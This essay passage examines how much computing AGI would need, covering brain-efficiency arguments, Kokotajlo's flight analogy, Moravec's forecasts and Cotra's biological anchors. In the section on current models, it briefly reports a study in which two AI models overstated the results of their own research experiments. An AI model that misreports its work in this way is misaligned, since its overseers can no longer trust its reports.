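Evolution changes organisms in small steps, and each step has to leave an animal that can survive. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a gap in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus has its fibres behind those cells, so it has no blind spot. An engineer could redesign the human eye to remove this fault, but evolution would have to remove it through a series of eyes that all worked.

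Evolution also had to build brains from slow, unreliable cells, and it selected people for surviving and raising children. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a school of thought that expects AGI to become far more efficient than the brain for these reasons. On this view, evolution hardly selected people for writing code or inventing technology, and it has had little time to adapt them to science.

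The same history can also support the view that engineered software could not do the same work with much less computing power. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that could think equally well with less of it would need less food. Evolution tested millions of animals in each generation for millions of generations, which gave it many chances to find such savings. This argument is strongest for abilities that animals have needed for a very long time, such as seeing and moving, and much weaker for recent ones such as algebra.

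Another reason to think evolution left little room for improvement is that artificial networks sometimes resemble brain circuits. Networks trained to classify images learn to detect edges in their first layers, as the visual cortex does. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* went further and wrote that language models and the brain's language areas compute basically the same thing in the same way. On this account, the brain's circuit is larger but uses only a few of its connections at a time, while a language model wastes operations by using all of its own for every word. The commenter called this uncontroversial, but Byrnes named several researchers who would disagree, including Jeff Hawkins and Josh Tenenbaum, who have quite different theories of how the mind works.

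Even a close resemblance between language models and the brain would be weak evidence that the brain's method is the best possible. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human ways of organising ideas. Evolution and gradient descent also both search by making small improvements, so they may both miss a better method that can't be reached that way.

Byrnes takes a position between the two schools. When people propose a better way to structure intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does it or does something better. He guesses that only about half of the brain's computing goes to abilities AGI wouldn't need, such as smell. He sees more room for efficiency gains in the hardware. Programmers can build the same overall method out of whatever operations a chip does well, and chips may suit that method far better or far worse than neurons do.

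### The argument from birds and planes

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that people shouldn't infer from the brain's intricate and efficient design that a simple, wasteful one will fail. He is concerned with transformative AI, a test that AI could pass without being AGI, for example as a very powerful research tool. His argument has five premises:

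1. Evolution would have made the brain intricate, mysterious and efficient even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work.
2. These features of the brain are therefore almost no evidence that such a network would fail.
3. Finding a design that works gets easier as engineers get more of the resource that matters most.
4. For flight, that resource was engine power per kilogram, and planes arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle.
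5. For AI, the resources that matter most are the size of the network and the amount of training.

He concludes that transformative AI may well follow within a few years after people can first train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons for the first premise. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder, so animals had to evolve clever ways to get more out of a small one. They couldn't get ten times as much experience either, because a longer childhood means more chances to die, so some behaviours evolved as instincts. Natural selection was already acting on vast numbers of animals, so refinements could be tested without extra trials. And much of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want things that lead to reproduction, rather than to make them more capable.

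The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds of a hypothesis:

new odds that a simple design works = old odds × (chance of an intricate brain if a simple design works ÷ chance of an intricate brain if none does)

If evolution would produce an intricate brain in both cases, the two chances are nearly equal, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

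For the third premise, Kokotajlo imagines engines 100 times as powerful for their weight. With those, even a crude U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip could fly. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still have failed, but Kokotajlo's point is that more designs would work, so inventors would need less insight to find one.

Kokotajlo guessed that the fourth premise was true before checking it. He then found that the Wright brothers' engine had roughly the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and hired an assistant to collect figures for earlier and later engines. Many figures were missing, but the trend in engines reached bird muscle's ratio around the time powered flight began. He concludes that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the plane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

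Kokotajlo accepts that a particular feature of the brain could still be an obstacle, but anyone who claims this has to show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon after they have enough computing power. He tries to make that case for sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. An AI that ran a company or designed chips would need this ability because the world would change and its mistakes would be expensive. In 2021, decades of research had not produced networks that learned as quickly as people, and making networks larger helped too slowly. He found this a good argument but wasn't convinced, since someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that steering a plane was too hard. GPT-6 Astra has since needed fewer actions than the typical person to master unfamiliar games, which supports his doubts about the argument for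 at least one kind of task.

### Where the analogy breaks

The analogy between planes and birds is a good reply to anyone who infers a minimum computing requirement for AGI from how refined the brain is. But it gives little reason to expect that AGI could use less computing than a brain. Kokotajlo's simple network is ten times as large as a brain, and early planes used far more energy than birds. He argues that a wasteful design can succeed, which would be true even if every possible AGI needed more operations than a person does.

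No plane flew until engines produced about as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, but a better design later flew with much less, which shows that this level was not a minimum. In 1977 a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Condor*, a very light aircraft with enormous wings, around a course of more than a mile. He produced only a few watts per kilogram of his body weight, compared with about 100 watts per kilogram for the Wrights' engine.

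Flight also has a physical theory that explains why power and weight matter to both birds and planes. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence from which to calculate how many operations it requires. Engineers could also measure the power of a bird's muscles, but Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000.

Planes also can't do everything birds do, such as land on a branch or find their own food, but they succeeded because people mainly wanted to travel. Transformative AI could similarly leave out much of what people do, whereas AGI by definition has to cover the full range of intellectual work. The analogy therefore supports Kokotajlo's conclusion about transformative AI better than it would support the same conclusion about AGI. He himself calls flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like someone to study other inventions that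 had a natural counterpart.

### Old computers and the 286

Some people have claimed that AGI needs far less computing power than the brain. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He did not say which computers he meant, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could do at most 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, about one six-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

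McCarthy reasoned that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while a human player considers very few. McCarthy expected that a better understanding of how people play would lead to programs that played equally well with far less computation.

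Chess programs came to play well with less computation. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The improvement came mostly from better ways of choosing and judging positions, not from copying how people think.

The principle can't be right for every task, because some tasks, such as finding the largest of many numbers, need many operations however well the programmer understands them. McCarthy gave no argument that general intelligence is more like chess than like these tasks.

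Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim, that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, though the mind might have clumsier control of movement. He was answering the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had asked how much better software could get on existing hardware. He expected less from human programmers, and wouldn't be surprised if their best efforts ended at AGI on a home computer from 1995. He thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. Byrnes, who describes the exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knew of no written justification for either claim.

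A 286 can't do even a few operations on every pixel of live video. That would take about 28 million operations a second, and even the fastest 286s ran at about 25 million clock cycles a second, with most instructions taking several cycles. This objection rules out only a mind that processes full video. Blind people are generally intelligent, and a machine could do intellectual work by reading text or by looking at small images at a low frame rate.

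Byrnes's objection about memory is harder to avoid. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, enough for the plain text of about 30 books. Byrnes suspects that nothing could do everything a person does with so little stored knowledge, because the world is too complicated. A program can sometimes save memory by recomputing things when it needs them, but the 286 is probably too slow for that. Nobody has proved how much a mind has to know, so the objection is a strong reason to doubt the claim but doesn't refute it.

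### What chess suggests about science

Christiano made a more careful argument in 2018. He pointed out that a program with "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess far better than any human, though people once thought chess used all of a person's intelligence. Byrnes checked the insect comparison using a network like AlphaZero's, which he thinks has fewer than 50 million weights, and a honeybee's brain, which has perhaps a billion synapses.

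Counting weights understates how much computing the chess program does, because the network applies many of its weights separately to each of the board's 64 squares, and the program runs the network on thousands of positions before it chooses a move. A better comparison is the phone that ran Pocket Fritz 4, whose processor ran at about 5 × 10⁸ cycles a second. If each of a bee's billion synapses receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, as Carlsmith assumes for people, the bee's brain has 10⁸ to 10⁹ synaptic events a second. Grandmaster-level chess therefore took roughly as much computing as a bee's brain does, which is about a two-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain.

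Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He considers it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both. He also expects the brain's methods to be close to as efficient as possible for at least some tasks, so he doesn't think every task will be like chess.

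Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules fit on a page, and a program can calculate the exact result of any move. A scientist has to draw on a large store of facts and often can't tell what an experiment will show without running it. Chess shows that how difficult a task seems to people is a poor guide to how much computing it needs, but the factor of two million can't be applied to science.

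### What current models use

Language models do a much wider range of intellectual work than chess programs, and some companies publish the size of theirs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, uses 49 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight and 50 tokens a second, it needs

2 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × 50 ≈ 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, about half of his lowest estimate, and 6% of what an RTX 4090 can do. The formula leaves out the computation needed to look back at earlier text, which grows with the text's length, but including it wouldn't change the order of magnitude for a short conversation.

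A model can produce text this cheaply partly because it uses few of its weights at a time. DeepSeek V3, an earlier model, has 671 billion weights, most of them in small specialist networks called experts. Each layer that contains experts has one that the model always uses and 256 others, from which it picks eight for each token. The model uses 37 billion weights per token, or about one in eighteen. So engineers have already adopted some of the sparseness that the commenter considered an advantage of the brain.

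The model still has to store all its weights. At one byte each, DeepSeek V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, which would fill 28 RTX 4090s. This is about seven times Byrnes's upper limit for what a person has learned, but 150 times less than one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take. The model also has to read weights from memory fast enough. To produce 50 tokens a second for one user, DeepSeek V4 Pro has to read about 2.5 × 10¹² bytes a second, which is more than two RTX 4090s can manage, although one card could easily do the arithmetic. Data centres read less per token by serving many users at once, but the saving is smaller for models with experts, because different users' tokens need different experts.

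The figure of 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s also describes a single copy writing one token at a time. Two hundred copies working together on a job do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate for one brain. A single copy does about 10¹⁵ FLOP when it reads 10,000 tokens in a second, text that a person would need half an hour to read. So a fair comparison would count all the operations that go into a finished piece of work, including drafts, reasoning and failed attempts.

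The more serious difficulty is that the models don't do all the work that people do. Leading models have solved major open problems in mathematics, but Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) found that two of them failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

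It is hard to tell from such failures how much compute AGI would need to run. The models may need more operations per token, or only better training. Until a model can do the whole range of work, its size is evidence about the compute needed for the tasks it can do, not for AGI.

### How fast software is reducing the computing needed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older result. In his question to Yudkowsky, Ngo cited OpenAI's estimate of a 44-fold improvement over seven years for image classifiers. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the required computing takes between 2 and 22 months to halve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, or a halving every four or five months.

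In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computing needed about 44-fold over six years.

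| Estimate | Subject | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cited by Ngo | Training image classifiers | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Training small language models | 1.9-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training language models | 1.5-fold to 64-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | AI models across many benchmarks | about 6-fold |

A sixfold gain each year would compound to more than 46,000-fold over six years, compared with Patel and Han's 44-fold. One likely reason for the gap is that Patel and Han trained small models. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 60,000 times less than Chinchilla's, and many improvements help mainly at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which dividing a model into experts might save only about 10% in a small training run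 but make a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible. Some of the progress that people credit to software may therefore require larger computers.

These estimates mostly concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas a limit on running an AGI concerns the compute needed to run one. That requirement has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

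Developers get this saving partly by using more computing power in training. According to Patel and Han, the leading models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as would minimize the computing needed to train a model to the same performance, because a smaller model takes less computing to run. Developers can also train a large model first and then teach a small one to imitate it, which works better than training the small model on its own. So a program that needs little computing to run may exist even if finding it requires a great deal.

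Progress at the leading companies seems to have sped up in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

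That doesn't mean software improved seven times as fast, because a company can also reduce loss by using more computing power. A commenter, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect within a few months. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the pace won't last.

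Software may still account for much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of it.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. But o3 also uses more operations for each answer, because it writes out long reasoning first.

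Broader capability measures don't show the sudden change of pace that OpenAI's loss does. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

These rates don't show where progress will stop. If a sixfold yearly gain continued, and applied to running models as well as training them, the computing needed for a task would fall a hundredfold in under three years. But researchers can measure such gains only for results that some model has already achieved, and no one has measured them for the full range of intellectual work.

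### A brain-like learner on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) doubts that today's language models are the right guide to how much computing power AGI needs. He predicts a different kind of program that learns as the cortex does. He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card will be enough to run it at human level and speed, and even to train it from scratch.

He argues that the cortex uses roughly the same learning method everywhere and starts out almost blank. The method must be fairly simple, because its instructions fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers.

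This is a reason to think the program is short, but a short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that each main part of a language model can be described in a page or less. Training a leading model still takes around 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

Other commenters doubted that a much better method exists. One noted that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models. This suggests that the designs share a limit and that most gains come from scale. The commenter also quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another reader replied that the whole approach might have this limit, in which case a different approach could avoid it.

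A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia thought that the cortex does roughly what a language model does, and that language models mainly lack the older brain structures beneath it. If so, AGI would be a language model with additions, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to fit on one card.

Byrnes also argued that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, so existing human knowledge limits them. A reader objected that models can also learn by trial and error when a computer can check their answers, as it can with a formal proof. Models have since solved open mathematical problems whose answers were not in any human text, which supports the reader's objection.

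Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding the method Byrnes has in mind, and some readers saw no reason to expect anyone to find it soon. One commenter partly answered this objection by pointing out that experiments using as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime have only recently become affordable, at roughly $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but thought such reasons alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

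The claim about training depends heavily on how much computing the brain does. At Carlsmith's central estimate, 30 years of learning take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 about 380 years at full speed. Byrnes estimates that a program using the brain's methods directly would need 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP over 30 years. The card could do that in two weeks to five months. Most of the difference comes from his choice of low figures for synapses and spikes and from the factor of 100 that he admits he can't justify. Only a working program of this kind could show whether that factor is right.

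## How forecasts that used the brain as a yardstick have fared

Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows how much computing power it needs. But people have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Their hardware forecasts have mostly come true, but their dates for AGI also depended on guesses about software, which were much less accurate.

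### Moravec's dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. To predict when machines would match it, he worked out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks who used pen and paper. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, says this took months of library research. He extended the trend and predicted that machines would match the brain in about 40 years.

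Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, repeated his forecast with a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He still expected a home computer to match the brain around 2030, because computers had begun to improve faster. He thought their performance was now doubling every year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by little more than three years.

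| Moravec's prediction | Date he gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ operations a second from a $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003 |
| 10¹³ from a $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | Graphics cards under $1,000 reached this by 2017 |
| 10¹⁴ from the largest supercomputers | about 2008 | The largest reached 10¹⁵ in 2008 |
| 10¹⁴ from a home computer | before 2030 | An RTX 4090 came close in 2022 |
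| Machines surpass people in every important way | about 2038 | Still open |

The graphics cards make the forecasts look slightly better than they were, because Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose processor, and a graphics card reaches full speed only on work that it can split into many similar pieces. Even so, the hardware arrived on time or early.

Moravec's *Mind Children* predicts a supercomputer with the brain's computing power by around 2010, and expects robots to overtake people within 50 years. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents him as predicting strong AI itself for around 2010, a forecast that would have failed. In 1998 Moravec argued that AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when so many real people were available. He also blamed the field's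 slow progress on a shortage of affordable computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second.

Moravec was wrong about who would get the biggest machines. AI companies now use some of the largest computers in the world, because they can copy a finished model and sell it to millions of people. Moravec came close to this idea when he suggested that factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot.

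Part of Moravec's evidence for his estimate of the brain's computing power, a comparison with Deep Blue, has not held up. Deep Blue's chess playing was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. But the phone that ran Pocket Fritz 4 ran at only about 5 × 10⁸ cycles a second, and the same reasoning would put the brain at thirty times that, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰. The comparison depended on how good chess programs were in 1997, so it was weak evidence about the brain.

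In the interview, Moravec said that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted and wouldn't take much longer. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules, each written for a particular ability, and had not foreseen that neural networks would so quickly learn to pass for people in conversation. In 1988 he had disagreed with researchers who thought that the right algorithm would produce human-level intelligence on a small machine. The programs that worked over the past decade needed a great deal of computing, which supports his side of that argument.

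### From a brain to a training requirement

Moravec's brain figure is an estimate of the compute needed to run an AI system. In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, which need not be AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who summarised the report on his blog, Cold Takes, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating all the human work that advances science and technology.

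Most of Cotra's estimates start from an artificial network that does about as much computing as a brain. She took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allowed ten times as much, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. The network would then use 10¹⁶ FLOP on each second of experience. She gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and used the data needs of smaller networks to estimate that it would take around 10¹³ training examples. The calculation is then

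training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example are what Cotra called the effective horizon length. Epoch AI explains this as how much data a developer needs to determine whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets its answer at once. A network that learns to run a company might have to wait a year to find out whether a decision was good. If the horizon is 30 seconds, the total is

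10¹⁶ × 30 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, or whether this was the right way to think about the problem, so she used six "anchors".

| Anchor | What it assumes | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns as a person does by age 32 (10²⁴ FLOP), but about 1,000 times less efficiently | 10²⁷ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each example lasts from a second to some minutes | 3 × 10³⁰ |
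| Genome | The network has as many weights as the genome has bytes, and each example lasts about a generation | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example lasts from some minutes to days | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example lasts from weeks to decades | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

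The genome anchor needs far fewer examples than a brain-sized network does, because it has under a billion weights to set. But each example is very long, because a change to the genome is tested only by how many offspring an animal leaves after it grows up.

Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural network anchors and 5% on the lifetime anchor. Her figures for all six anchors are estimates of the computing power that training would need with 2020 methods.

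### From a requirement to a date

The rest of the forecast compares these requirements with the computing that developers can afford. Cotra projected how much developers would spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the FLOP needed. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, the number of FLOP that older algorithms would need to match the run. She then calculated the probability, for each year, that the largest affordable run would exceed the requirement.

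*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's blog post about the report on Astral Codex Ten, gives the forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A simple version of the calculation starts with GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If AGI needs 10³³ FLOP, effective compute has to grow by ten orders of magnitude. That takes 18 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, the rate Cotra's assumptions implied for the 2020s. At that rate, changing the requirement tenfold moves the date by only 1.8 years. Cotra's median was later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of the economy.

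### What evolution's success leaves out

Cotra included the evolution anchor as a very cautious estimate. If evolution's blind search produced intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers who copied it should need no more.

The computation evolution used on Earth may not be enough to repeat its search for general intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where the search succeeded. Suppose animals with neurons evolve on a million planets, and a billion more years of evolution produces general intelligence on just one. The inhabitants of that planet would calculate that intelligence took 10⁴¹ FLOP to evolve, but repeating the search would take about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. We can't tell from our own history whether Earth was that lucky.

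The objection is weaker for abilities that evolved several times. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their last common ancestor with us was a much simpler animal. People would exist to ask the question whether or not crows were clever, so the cleverness of crows is evidence that evolution reaches this level fairly easily, but the step from there to science happened only once.

Other considerations lower the estimate. Nearly all the computation counted in this anchor took place in nematodes, worms whose nervous systems had little to do with the evolution of human thought. Evolution also didn't select directly for intelligence, and an engineer who did could skip most of the search. Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of this anchor in 2023 and tried to estimate how much each would change it. Because the corrections are large in both directions, 10⁴¹ is neither a safe upper limit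 nor a likely value.

### Whether the figure says anything about dates

Yudkowsky thinks using the brain as a yardstick is no help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because brains and future AI systems use computing in such different ways. He lists three things that determine the timing: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. A forecast needs all three, but forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. They have little idea how fast the second will grow, and almost none about the third.

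He also found it suspicious that Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of about 2050, fit Platt's law, an old joke that every forecast puts AI 30 years away.

Karnofsky replied in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and in a longer response to Yudkowsky. He reads the report as estimating when one very expensive way of building transformative AI becomes affordable. By then, he argues, somebody will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper way. A new kind of AI could therefore bring the date forward but needn't push it back. He treats the estimated computing requirement as a sufficient amount, in the sense used for the brain itself.

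Yudkowsky replied that an amount of computing power can be sufficient only for a design that works. He doubted that training a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would produce a human-level mind, and suspected that its progress would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work, given enough computing power and decades of improvements.

Developments since then have supported Karnofsky on this point. Pretraining loss was still falling in 2026, and the models are still neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. This isn't an exact test of his view, because developers have changed the models' design and added reinforcement learning.

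Karnofsky's reading also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2052 is a rough latest date, AGI in 2030 would be consistent with it, and the report would give little indication of how much earlier to expect AGI. Cotra herself offered the date as a rough central estimate, because she thought some of her assumptions made it too late and others made it too early.

In response to Platt's law, Karnofsky argued that "a few decades away" had been a good guess for a few decades. When he wrote, he expected transformative AI in about 2060. He thought a 1988 forecast that it would arrive between 2010 and 2020 looked impressive compared with the common assumption that no such AI was coming.

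### What the forecast got wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. By February 2026, most estimates for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That month, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He asked why a report that had correctly predicted the boom in AI computing gave a date that now looked about 20 years too late.

He used a 2025 analysis in which John Crox compared earlier assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what happened after 2020. Crox examined Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's version.

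Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computing. They ignored the fact that companies would run each training job for longer, which was a small error. Their large error was in algorithmic progress. They assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. The difference compounds quickly:

- At 30% a year, ten years of progress make training 14 times as efficient.
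- At 200% a year, ten years make it 59,000 times as efficient.

Together with the smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, which gave AGI in 2030. The simple calculation gives about the same date, since ten orders of magnitude of growth from 2020 take just under ten years at 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve quickly on a clear benchmark but can't directly practise on a task that no system can do yet. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead. He argues that the image task was already easy, so researchers had found most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to get better.

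Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist cited this as a reason for doubt, since a long and careful report could depend on one or two quick guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used a single value for the rate of progress instead of a range. As a result, the forecast looked more certain than it was and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most people now expect.

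Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one bad input made the forecast wrong. This reasonably explains why the forecast differs from current opinion, but it doesn't yet test the forecast against reality, because the 2030 date is also only a forecast.

### Whether the anchors were the weak part

A critic of Alexander's review argued that it was too lenient on the report, because the anchors had no connection with reality. A chain of rough guesses can work well when each is off by about a factor of two, since some errors cancel. Five such guesses typically leave the answer off by less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, being careful about the others doesn't help. On this view, a method that seriously counts the computing done by nematodes is already flawed, and averaging its results with more sensible ones hides the flaw.

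Alexander argues that the extreme anchors balance each other. He puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, well above Cotra's central figure, but says the forecast barely changes if one removes every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The critic was not reassured, and compared this to an economist's forecast for next year that included both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, that would be no reason to trust the middle of the range.

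The critic also pointed out that Kokotajlo, who has praised Cotra's model, kept its framework but replaced the brain-based anchors with his own estimate of the computing required.

At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year, so algorithmic progress mattered more than the choice among the middle anchors. It also means that a forecast can get the requirement badly wrong and still give a sensible date. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher than Cotra's medium-horizon figure, AGI would arrive about three years later. Even a perfect prediction of the year would therefore be very weak evidence that the brain was the right yardstick.

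They also disagree about whether AI has changed in the way Yudkowsky expected. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering. The critic thinks a forecast based on training compute would miss this kind of change. Alexander calls it interesting but too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A reader of the critic's reply partly agreed with Alexander, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

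### How much computing the largest models use

The anchors are easier to judge against the computing that companies have used. Epoch AI's records, as presented by Our World in Data in December 2026, show that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some of the best models used much less compute. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He added that public estimates for Claude had usually been too high, so the figure for Astra may be too high as well. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos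 and Fable, could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most" models were below that level.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 times a person's lifetime compute on Carlsmith's central estimate. But Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, and each FLOP now achieves more. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, six years of progress multiply the effect of a FLOP by

3⁶ ≈ 730

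A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP then corresponds to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in Cotra's terms, and GPT-6 Astra to about 7 × 10²⁹. Both are well above the lifetime anchor of 10²⁷. Astra is at about a quarter of the short-horizon anchor and about 1/4,000 of the medium-horizon one. With Ho and colleagues' faster estimate of sixfold a year, Astra would be at more than ten times the short-horizon anchor.

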